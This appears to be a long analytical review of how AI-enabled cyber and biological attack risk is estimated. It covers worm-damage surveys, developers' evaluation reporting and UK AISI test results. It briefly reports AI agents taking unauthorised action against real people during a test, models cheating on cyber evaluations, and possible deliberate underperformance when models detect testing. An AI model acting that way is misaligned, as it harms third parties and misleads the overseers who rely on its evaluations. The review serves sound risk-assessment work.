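Both attacks could have been much worse. A researcher found a kill switch in WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine it to Ukraine. Simple worst-case extrapolations range from $25 billion, the cost of replacing 5% of the world's computers, to $3.9 trillion, the damage if WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another 13 hours. Halstead and Righetti doubt the higher figure because defenders would have disconnected their machines, and a company that has already stopped work loses little from further infections. The insurer Lloyd's modelled similar attacks in 2019 and estimated damage of $85–193 billion.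 Because security has improved since 2017, Halstead and Righetti take about $150 billion as the upper limit for an attack today.

The lower limit is less consistent, at $10 billion in the chapter on damage but $1 billion in the risk model. If the lower and upper limits mark the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the median attack costs $39 billion with the $10 billion limit and $12 billion with the $1 billion limit, so the choice of lower limit alone can change the result threefold.

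### Why powerful exploits are the bottleneck

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti call the most powerful ones "elite exploits". These need no action by the victim, give the attacker extensive control, and work on more than ten million systems. They argue that developing elite exploits is much harder than all the other work of making a destructive worm.

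Their main evidence is the leak of such exploits in April 2017, when a hacking group published ones that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, had developed for its own use. Within eleven weeks, North Korea had used them in WannaCry and Russia had used them in NotPetya. These are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use. Before 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected millions of machines. This suggests that plenty of people are willing to release worms and that better security stops them.

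Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers pay $1–7 million for one, while software comparable to the destructive part of the 2017 worms sells for about $1,000. If tens of thousands of individual hackers could develop elite exploits, the price would collapse.

However, the leak is also evidence that the other steps are hard. For several weeks, anyone could download the exploits and many computers were still vulnerable, but no individual hacker launched a major destructive worm. Even North Korea's state hackers made numerous errors in WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti accept that these steps could hold back less skilled attackers, unless AI helps with them too. They think AI probably would help, because writing exploits and writing the rest of a worm both draw on general coding ability.

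### The condition and the survey

The estimate depends on a hypothetical test result, which Halstead and Righetti call "Elite Exploit Uplift". In this scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. These hackers are professionals who can spend up to $10,000 on an operation, which puts them at the second level of the RAND scale that SaferAI also used. The AI has no safeguards, and its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it.

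A developer could run this study and compare the result with the condition, as with Righetti's laboratory threshold for biology. The developer's existing tests of whether a model can write exploits on its own would not be enough, because the condition is about what hackers of limited skill achieve with the model's help.

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts took part, though two experts answered a shorter version. In December and January, 13 superforecasters and four experts responded. With so few experts, one person's answer can change the expert median substantially.

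The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the researchers' own estimates. This avoids the problem with Righetti's epidemic model, whose reviewers saw his estimates before giving theirs. But the respondents could not discuss their answers with each other, so misunderstandings may have gone unnoticed.

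### Willingness, capability and damage

The risk model is much simpler than SaferAI's. For each of five groups of attackers, it multiplies the chance that the group is able to make a destructive worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to release it that year. If *p₁* to *p₅* are the results for the five groups, then

*expected annual damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack*

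The expression in square brackets is the chance of at least one attack. The model counts only the first major attack in a year because that attack could inspire imitators or lead defenders to improve their security, and Halstead and Righetti had no good way to model either effect.

The table lists the median baseline estimates from researchers, experts and superforecasters, in that order. "Other tasks" means making the worm once the exploits are available.

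| Attackers | Willing | Able to develop exploits | Able to do the other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Single professional | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| State team of 100 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| Leading state's team of 1,000 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

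The largest disagreements are about how willing criminal groups and states are to attack, and how capable the groups in the middle are. Individual estimates differ even more than the medians. Some experts gave the state teams of 100 a 1–5% chance of being able to develop the exploits, while several others gave them more than 50%.

Multiplying the medians puts the annual chance of a major attack without further AI progress at about 4% with the researchers' figures, 38% with the experts' and 26% with the superforecasters'. These products only approximate the simulated results. Two attacks occurred between 2009 and 2025, which implies an annual chance of about 12%.

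Most of the experts' 38% comes from leading states. By their figures, these states alone would launch such a worm about once every three years, or about eight times between 1998 and 2023. Only one was recorded in that period, NotPetya, and it also damaged Russian companies. The researchers' 3% fits this history much better. They also make a good argument about criminals, based on the gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008, which infected about ten million machines and then hardly used them, apparently because the worm had attracted too much attention.

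Halstead and Righetti moved their own capability estimates for the groups in the middle towards the survey's answers, so agreement between their estimates and the survey is not independent support for those figures.

In the model, AI that meets the condition adds $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The 90% interval for each group's total, with or without AI, spans one to two orders of magnitude.

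Much of the increase depends on whether AI also helps with the other tasks. If single professionals had a 25% chance of being able to develop the exploits and nothing else changed, their chance of an attack, using the researchers' medians, would be 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7% a year. At $12 billion per attack, that would add only about $0.2 billion. If AI also made the other tasks easy for them, the chance would be 21% and the added damage about $2.5 billion. With the experts' medians, the first calculation gives no increase, because the experts put single professionals' chance of completing the other tasks at 0%.

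The condition also does not fit the model's structure very well. The model assumes that all members of a group are equally capable, but under the condition a quarter of them are capable. According to the survey, there are 10,000 to 100,000 single professionals, so a quarter would be at least 2,500 people. If there is an 85% chance that somebody in the whole group is willing, and willingness is independent of skill, there is a 38% chance that somebody in the capable quarter is willing. The model instead multiplies 25% by 85% to get 21%. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that they should perhaps have included the number of attackers as a separate factor.

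### Asking for the total

In the first round, respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, the approach that SaferAI's critic had recommended. The medians for 2026 were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion, baseline | about 12% | 5% |
| Same, if AI meets the condition | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
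| Same, if AI meets the condition | $67 billion | $33 billion |

On both questions, the risk rises roughly three to five times. But the direct estimates of added damage, $52 billion from the median expert and $23 billion from the median superforecaster, are much higher than the model's $1–10 billion. Some of the difference arises because the model counts only the first major attack.

A bigger reason is probably the small chance that respondents gave to enormous losses. The median superforecaster put the baseline chance of $1–10 trillion in damage at 0.1%. Using the middle of that range, $5.5 trillion, that chance adds $5.5 billion a year, more than half of the $10 billion total. Halstead and Righetti's own worst cases are far below a trillion dollars. They consider the baseline totals implausible because the historical average is about $1 billion a year, and they give more weight to their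 other methods.

The answers about a $10 billion attack are easier to reconcile with history. Halstead and Righetti convert the baseline probabilities into expected annual damage from the first such attack. They get $2.4 billion from the experts' answers (90% interval $0.47–12 billion) and $0.99 billion from the superforecasters' answers ($0.11–7.8 billion).

The relative increase is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, as in Righetti's epidemic model. But the respondents had just read a summary arguing that exploits are the bottleneck, so the increase does not independently confirm this.

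Halstead and Righetti do not say how much risk is acceptable, but they mention two possible limits: $1 billion in California's AI safety law and $100 billion in OpenAI's framework. NotPetya would have exceeded California's limit, but only a near-worst-case worm would reach OpenAI's. Neither limit can be compared directly with expected damage per year.

### Safeguards and early access for defenders

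Respondents compared unrestricted release with two other policies:

- Companies keep their models proprietary, train them to refuse requests for exploits, and protect them against jailbreaks and theft.
- Selected defenders get a version without refusals four months before everyone else. They are Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security researchers. After that, anyone can download the model.

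The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion attack. Respondents disagreed strongly about the size of the effect, and some expected it to be small.

Respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. They worried that a capable group could steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Companies would also have trouble telling an attacker from a security researcher, since both look for flaws. Refusals therefore hinder some of the people who would otherwise fix the software.

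Several respondents considered a four-month lead too short for defenders, who have a great deal of software to protect. After defenders find and fix a flaw, users still have to install the update. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to do so. Halstead and Righetti think it now takes two weeks to three months for 90% of users to install updates for widely used software. If so, a four-month lead could be enough for flaws that defenders find and fix in the first few weeks, but not for those they find later.

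Over longer periods, AI may help defenders more than attackers, because software companies can use it to find flaws before they release a product. Halstead and Righetti expect this benefit to begin 6–12 months after the AI tools become available, as new software replaces old. Their model of added damage leaves out all benefits to defenders, so it fits the first few months after the tools become available better than later years.

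### Claude Mythos and the outdated forecasts

When the survey began, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits. According to Halstead and Righetti's summary, the median expert expected the condition to be met in 2031 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. In April 2026, a few months after the second round, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos.

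Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. As with the virology test, the respondents seem to have expected progress to take years longer than it did.

However, the condition has not clearly been met. None of the exploits that Anthropic described has all the features of an elite exploit. One came close but worked on software that too few systems use. Anthropic's expert teams also had very large computing budgets, so their results do not show what a single hacker with $10,000 could do. Anthropic initially gave only about 150 vetted organisations access to Mythos. Halstead and Righetti, who did not study Mythos in depth, conclude only that they cannot easily rule out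 that a freely available version without safeguards would meet the condition.

The estimates of past damage do not depend on how good AI is, and neither does most of the evidence on who would want to release a worm. The three- to fivefold increase is still usable as a rough answer to the survey question. But the arrival dates are outdated, and so is the baseline, which assumes no AI progress after 2025. Anyone who measured a later model against that baseline would credit the model with some uplift that attackers could already get from other models.

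The policy estimates also need updating. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos resembles the early-access policy, but it gives many more defenders access and has no fixed date for making the model public. The defenders' lead would last until somebody released an equally capable open-weight model, and the survey included no question about how long that might take.

If AI makes powerful exploits easy to develop, the other tasks become the bottleneck, and the most useful figure to re-estimate would be the share of lone hackers who could complete those tasks with AI. The 17 survey respondents, who had not seen Mythos, estimated how capable such hackers already were, and their median answers were 0% and 7%.

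GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a web page that summarises the work, presents the survey results without mentioning that they predate Mythos. Its readers could miss this problem, which the abstract of the full report does mention.

Halstead and Righetti also exclude worms that use AI to change their own code as they spread. They acknowledge that such worms might not need elite exploits, and so could be dangerous at a lower level of AI capability. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has since described a prototype of an adaptive worm. According to Scientific American, the researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment, and it does not rely on a single weakness as older worms did. An estimate for this kind of worm would need a different test condition, because a study of elite exploits could find no uplift even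 as the risk from adaptive worms rose.

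## How outside estimates depend on developers' published evidence

Halstead and Righetti could estimate the damage from past worms without any AI company's help. But to judge whether Claude Mythos met their condition, they had to rely on what Anthropic had published about it. Developers' evidence enters other outside estimates too, in three ways:

- The modeller uses a number that the developer measured, such as a test score.
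- The modeller can choose only among the tests that the developer decided to run and publish.
- The modeller asks experts who formed their opinions partly by reading developers' reports.

Each of these makes an outside estimate less useful as a check on the developer's assessment.

### A biological model without numbers

In July 2026, a group including researchers at Brown University and the French safety organisation CeSIA published *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which proposes common thresholds that outsiders could audit. Its biological model divides an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining material, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evading controls. The model multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage, as SaferAI does for cyberattacks. For obtaining material and for delivery, an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another, so the model combines the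 routes' probabilities. It then multiplies the overall probability of success by the number of attempts a year and the casualties per successful attack.

The paper gives no values for these factors, because nobody has observed a complete attack of this kind and the available AI tests mostly cover planning and troubleshooting. It describes only what a threshold would look like. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine their answers. A model would cross the threshold if its uplift exceeded a set factor at the 90th percentile of the results. The paper suggests a factor of two, which comes from Anthropic's own trials. The uplift would also have to be concentrated in obtaining material, formulation and delivery, where physical work and hands-on skill are the main obstacles.

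This last condition assumes that better planning changes little while the physical stages remain difficult. That holds for the absolute increase in risk but not for the relative increase. If AI raises the success rate of planning from 40% to 80%, the probability of a complete attack doubles, however small it was before. The relative increase is small only if attackers already plan successfully nearly every time. The condition is therefore a separate judgement about which stages matter, and the stages it emphasises have the least evidence. None of the tests the paper considers measures delivery specifically.

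### Where the uplift table comes from

The paper includes a table of existing evidence on biological uplift, covering seven models released between 2024 and 2026. It lists most of the table's sources in a single note, so readers have to work out where many of the entries came from.

| Entry | Content | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 | About 52% | SecureBio |
| Same test, five older models | About 30% to 42% | Not given for each score |
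| Same test, Mythos Preview | Not reported | None |
| Long written questions, five older models | Partly to fully saturated (little room left for a higher score) | Apparently system cards |
| Long written questions, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | Not reported | None |
| Uplift, GPT-4o | No significant effect | RAND |
| Uplift, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 1.82 and 1.97 times | Anthropic |
| Uplift, Claude Opus 4.6 | Ruling out the higher threshold is "less clear" | Anthropic |
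| Uplift, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | Expert testing without a figure; "modest" | Apparently OpenAI |
| Uplift, Mythos Preview | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | Anthropic |
| Threshold status, all seven models | Each company's own conclusion | Developers |

The table attributes only two of its 28 entries to a named outside body, and one of those is doubtful. RAND published its study in January 2024, months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the result must be for older models.

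SecureBio helped create the virology test, but developers also run it on their own models, so a given score may not be independent. The note also cites an analysis by Epoch AI but does not specify which entries it supports. If Epoch took a score from a system card, the score would still be the developer's own, though the citation would make it look independent. The table has rows for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but the reference list has no system card for either.

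The uplift figures also depend on which of Anthropic's trials the paper uses. Anthropic's planning trial gave a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, but the table lists 1.82, from "raw protocol scores", apparently in a different trial. Only the first figure is above the suggested factor of two.

The paper's table gives only a verbal finding for Mythos Preview, but the virology trial described in *RSP Evaluations* gave a ratio of about 2.5. The paper describes measured uplift across a whole attack as low and uneven, because it rose slightly from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and then seemed to fall with Opus 4.6. If the Mythos trial is comparable to the earlier ones, that description is out of date.

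### A cyber estimate that hardly uses the test score

For cyberattacks, the paper estimates that a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in damage a year if the public could use it. The calculation starts with $500 billion a year in worldwide damage (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion), an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that combines surveys of victims with spending on security. The paper divides this total among ten types of attack and assumes that the model would lead to 2–20% more attempts, depending on the type.

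The evidence on capability comes from a UK AI Security Institute test in which an AI model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, though the paper takes the GPT-5.5 result from OpenAI's system card. The paper uses Mythos Preview's result as a 60% chance of success against large companies. Elsewhere, it estimates the same chance at 8.4% by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of such an attack. The researchers acknowledge this difference but do not resolve it.

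An error in the developer's score would have little effect on the total, but only because the estimate depends so heavily on assumptions. The added damage is $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5's result and still $49.9 billion with a model that never completes the attack. Nearly three-quarters of the headline figure comes from phishing, email fraud, simple malware and ransomware against smaller companies, for which the researchers assumed the effect of AI themselves.

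One of those assumptions is that AI affects only the additional attacks. If the existing attackers also reached the higher success rates that the paper gives for the less sophisticated types and for attacks on large companies, the added damage would be about $164 billion.

Estimates of how much safeguards help also depend on assumptions. Restricting the model to vetted customers lowers the estimate to $0.32 billion, but the researchers chose the size of that reduction without any measurements. They call for audits of how often identity checks, monitoring and refusals fail.

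### Berkeley's phishing case study

Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also want to replace developers' verbal thresholds with estimates of risk. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), they propose Bayesian networks, the kind of diagram SaferAI uses. One advantage is that a network can combine different kinds of evidence, and its probabilities can be updated when new evidence arrives.

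Their case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access to a computer. The network links AI's command of language, the attackers' profile and the strength of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. It is only an illustration, and the paper does not calculate a risk figure, but it does collect evidence that could supply the probabilities:

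| Question | Source | Link to AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How do attackers use AI? | Threat reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Developers find and select the cases |
| How common is phishing? | Security companies, an industry group, the FBI and a British government survey | None that is direct |
| How well do AI-written messages work? | Academic experiments | Researchers test developers' models themselves |
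| How well can AI detect phishing? | Academic experiments | Same |

Developers contribute most to the first question, and their choices about what to report can affect the apparent trend. In 2023, Google reported that attackers were making little use of generative AI. In January 2025, it described groups using AI for many tasks, from researching targets to writing code. Jackson and colleagues treat this as confirming Google's prediction that the threat would grow. But they note that the earlier report covered AI misuse in general, while every case in the later one involved Google's own model, Gemini. Google can see far more of what people do with Gemini than with other tools, so part of the apparent growth may come from better data.

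The phishing figures are more independent of developers, but they do not isolate AI's effect. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. The series begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release and does not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products.

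The academic experiments provide the most direct evidence on uplift. In one, a fully automated system researched its targets and sent them phishing messages, and 54% clicked on the link. Messages from human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages had a click rate of 12%. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If every organisation had such a filter and both rates carried over to real use, only about 1.5% of the AI-written messages would lead to a click. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many organisations use good filters, which testing an AI model cannot measure.

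### SaferAI's use of Claude

SaferAI's cyber models depend on Anthropic in two ways. Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's published results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set the level of "current AI" on Cybench, one of their two benchmarks. They also used the same model to simulate a panel of experts, which covered all nine scenarios and was the only panel for eight of them.

The Cybench score is the smaller problem because the benchmark's exercises are public, so another team could run them and find an error. The academics who built the other benchmark, BountyBench, produced its score for OpenAI's o3.

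The experts simulated by Claude are harder to check. Claude learned about AI and cybercrime from its training material, which probably included developers' reports, and Anthropic's later training shaped how it answers. Nobody has shown that this makes its estimates too low or too high. Comparing them with the estimates of SaferAI's human experts cannot show this either, because the human estimates may be wrong.

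### How an understated result passes through

The invented extortion groups from the introduction cause $20 million in damage a year without AI. Suppose that a new model would raise their chance of success from 4% to 8%, and nothing else changes. The developer's testers give the model too little computing time and find a rise to only 5%. An outside modeller then uses the published result:

| | True value | Estimate from the developer's result |
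| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success with AI | 8% | 5% |
| Annual damage with AI | $40 million | $25 million |
| Damage added by AI | $20 million | $5 million |

The developer, who rates the added risk as low, and the outsider, who estimates it at $5 million, have both missed three-quarters of the increase. They would have agreed whether the 5% was right or wrong, so their agreement does not make the 5% any more likely to be right.

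A separate test would provide real evidence. Suppose the developer reports 5%, and an independent team would also find about 5% four times out of five if the true value is 5%, but only one time out of five if it is 8%. A matching result would then favour the developer's figure over 8% by 4 to 1.

Test results may well understate what a model can do. In the UK institute's simulated network, a model's performance improved by up to 59% when testers gave it ten times as much computation. The institute also first reported three successes for Mythos Preview, then found six in a later evaluation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would have estimated $58.9 billion instead of $67.9 billion if it had used the earlier result. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and underperform, which the paper considers a possible explanation for Opus 4.6's weaker result.

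The same error is harder to see when the estimate comes from experts. If nine experts have all read the same mistaken claim that a model raises success to 5%, averaging their answers will not remove the mistake. Biosecurity experts probably have few other sources on what the strongest models can do without safeguards. The paper proposes filling gaps in the biological model with expert estimates, which could bring developers' results back into the model without a traceable citation.

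Developers also draw on outside estimates. Anthropic's February 2026 report cites Righetti's estimate, so an expert who reads both documents may count the same evidence twice.

### How completely developers report their tests

Outsiders already had incomplete information in 2025, when Ho and Berg reviewed the developers' biological tests. The table in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that comparison became harder in 2026, because all three of its "not reported" entries belong to the two models from April 2026. But the table also omits the Mythos trial result described in *RSP Evaluations*, so an empty entry does not prove that the developer published nothing.

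Developers also use different tests. Only Anthropic has published a trial of how much AI helps experts, and no other group can repeat it. Anthropic is also the only developer to report results on a test of whether models can design biological sequences with a given function, while only OpenAI has reported results on a newer test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI has not published the method for its tests of how well models use biological tools.

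Cyberattack scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on OpenAI's internal version of CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, but that version uses only some of the tasks. The best result the paper lists for the full public set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%. The fourfold difference between these scores may not reflect a real improvement.

Companies have also removed rules that outsiders could have checked. Anthropic's earlier policies named the biological evaluations that would show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The April 2026 version instead calls for a "compelling argument" and leaves the details to each system card. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. The company later dropped this criterion, and Jackson and colleagues could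 not find out why.

The remaining definitions do not always determine the result. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledges that many models already give significant help if its higher biological threshold is read literally. It still concludes that Opus 4.7 does not cross the threshold, because it thinks the wording fails to capture the risk it had in mind, and it plans to revise that wording. An outsider who applied the published definition to the same test results could reach the opposite conclusion.

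### Evidence that developers do not control

Public benchmarks let outsiders check a developer's score on any model they can use. But useful benchmarks quickly become too easy. The best models now solve about 93% of Cybench, so it is of little use for comparing them. Scores on a written virology test, high or low, are weak evidence about laboratory work.

Outsiders can also design their own tests and run them through public access, as the phishing researchers did, so the developer doesn't influence what is tested. But when a model refuses a request, the test may miss an ability that an attacker could reach by getting around the safeguards. This is a bigger problem in biology, where developers filter more strictly. Outsiders also can't test unreleased models this way.

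Incident data would show what attackers achieve in practice. The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, with $16.6 billion in reported losses. That is about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate for the whole world, partly because many victims never report the crime. Victims also rarely know whether the attacker used AI. New reporting requirements in California and the European Union may improve the data on cyberattacks, but there are no modern cases of large biological attacks.

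Laboratory trials measure what people can do with AI's help, so researchers don't have to infer human performance from a model's test score. Active Site's trial is the best example, but it tested beginners with models from mid-2025, and newer ones were available by the time its results came out. Trial organisers would need the developer's cooperation to learn what the latest models can do without safeguards.

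The UK institute's simulated network avoids several of these problems. It covers a whole attack, the best models still fail at it part of the time, and the institute runs it rather than the developer. But no other group has replicated the results.

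## What government AI institutes can see and what they publish

The simulated network belongs to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both test models before release, sometimes without safeguards, so they see far more internal evidence than the nonprofits and universities that produce most outside estimates. They should therefore be better able to estimate misuse risk, but neither seems to have published an estimate.

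### Access by agreement

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, written before the institute changed its name, AISI promises to assess new models both before and after deployment. But it cannot demand access to them. techUK (2024), a trade association, pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that developers still decide what to release. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations" in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

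According to The Next Web, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the company's cyber filters switched off. Such tests can cause harm. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, published on 5 May 2026, sets out CAISI's testing terms. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

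Officials from other US government agencies can take part in the tests through a joint taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Righetti suspects that security agencies have private data on attackers' intent, so their involvement could help in estimating it. But NIST's announcement does not mention developers' records of what users ask for or how often safeguards fail, so CAISI may lack those.

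In June 2026, President Trump gave other agencies the leading role in cyber testing. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement. The government finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

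### The 32-step network attack

AISI's best-known published results are about cyberattacks. In its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, in each attempt.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025.

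The model could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part, so AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The increase on the 32-step attack at least partly reflects a change in the model and is not a correction of an earlier mistake. With only ten attempts each, the size of the improvement is uncertain. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would still have at least three more successes about 13% of the time. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of its attempts, one more than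 in the OpenAI system card that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* used.

The simulation is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended companies once it has access to their networks, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI is building new simulations with active defences.

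High scores can also be misleading, because a model that cheats may pass without the skill the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete without human help. It uses a separate, larger set of exercises and measures the length of each by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the others. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

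To find the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date:

*H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)*

Here *H₀* is the time horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *d* is the doubling time. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and had lowered it to 4.7 months by February 2026. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI does not know whether these results are the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

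The exercises are now too easy to show how long a task a model can handle. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the exercises can't show its limit.

AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per exercise, a fortieth of what it allows in the simulated network. The limit makes models from different dates comparable, but the results understate what the newest models can do. Without it, those models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

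The trend before Mythos Preview does not depend heavily on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests on software tasks. But these checks only cover the fit to past results. AISI revised its estimate from 8 to 4.7 months within three months, and that change is a better guide to the uncertainty of any forecast from the curve.

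Even the slower rates are a problem for outside modellers. SaferAI needs about eight weeks to consult human experts on one attack scenario. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon grows by about 30% in that time.

### From test results to expected harm

These results measure only capability, which is one part of expected harm. In the introduction's invented example, an extortion group has to get into a company's systems, stay unnoticed and then collect payment. The simulated attack begins after the first step, involves no defenders who could notice it, and ends before anyone asks for money. Its success rate of six in ten is therefore not an estimate of the probability of any of the three steps.

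*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* took a 60% chance of success against large companies from the simulation. AISI's description of the simulation does not support that figure either, because large companies usually have people and software watching for intruders.

The doubling time is no easier to convert into damage, because damage need not double when the time horizon does. If an AI can already write a convincing fraudulent email, being able to work for longer adds little to that crime. For an attack that needs ten hours of expert work, growth from one hour to two may change little, while growth from eight to sixteen could make the attack possible. A modeller would need to know how much damage comes from attacks just beyond AI's current reach, which AISI's trend does not include.

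Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes an argument some sceptics have drawn from this gap. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but its release did not lead to a catastrophe. The sceptics are right that high scores do not lead straight to disaster, but only about two months had passed since the release, and catastrophic attacks are rare. The two major worm attacks between 2009 and 2025 suggest an annual chance of about 12%. If AI had tripled that to 36%, there would have been a 93% chance of two months without such an attack. OpenAI's safeguards may also have stopped some attackers.

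AISI also estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which is easier to use in a risk model. In July 2026, it reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This helps estimate how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as a restricted one, a question GovAI's survey on worms left out. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would be available between August and November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of the earlier trend. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI in July found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models.

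### Why there is no official risk figure

AISI's blog has posts from February 2024 to October 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions an estimate of how likely an AI-enabled attack is or how much damage to expect. The closest posts describe a way to measure how much AI helps with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime, and an example "safety case" for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and need not contain a probability. National risk registers rate the likelihood and impact of attacks, but other parts of government produce them.

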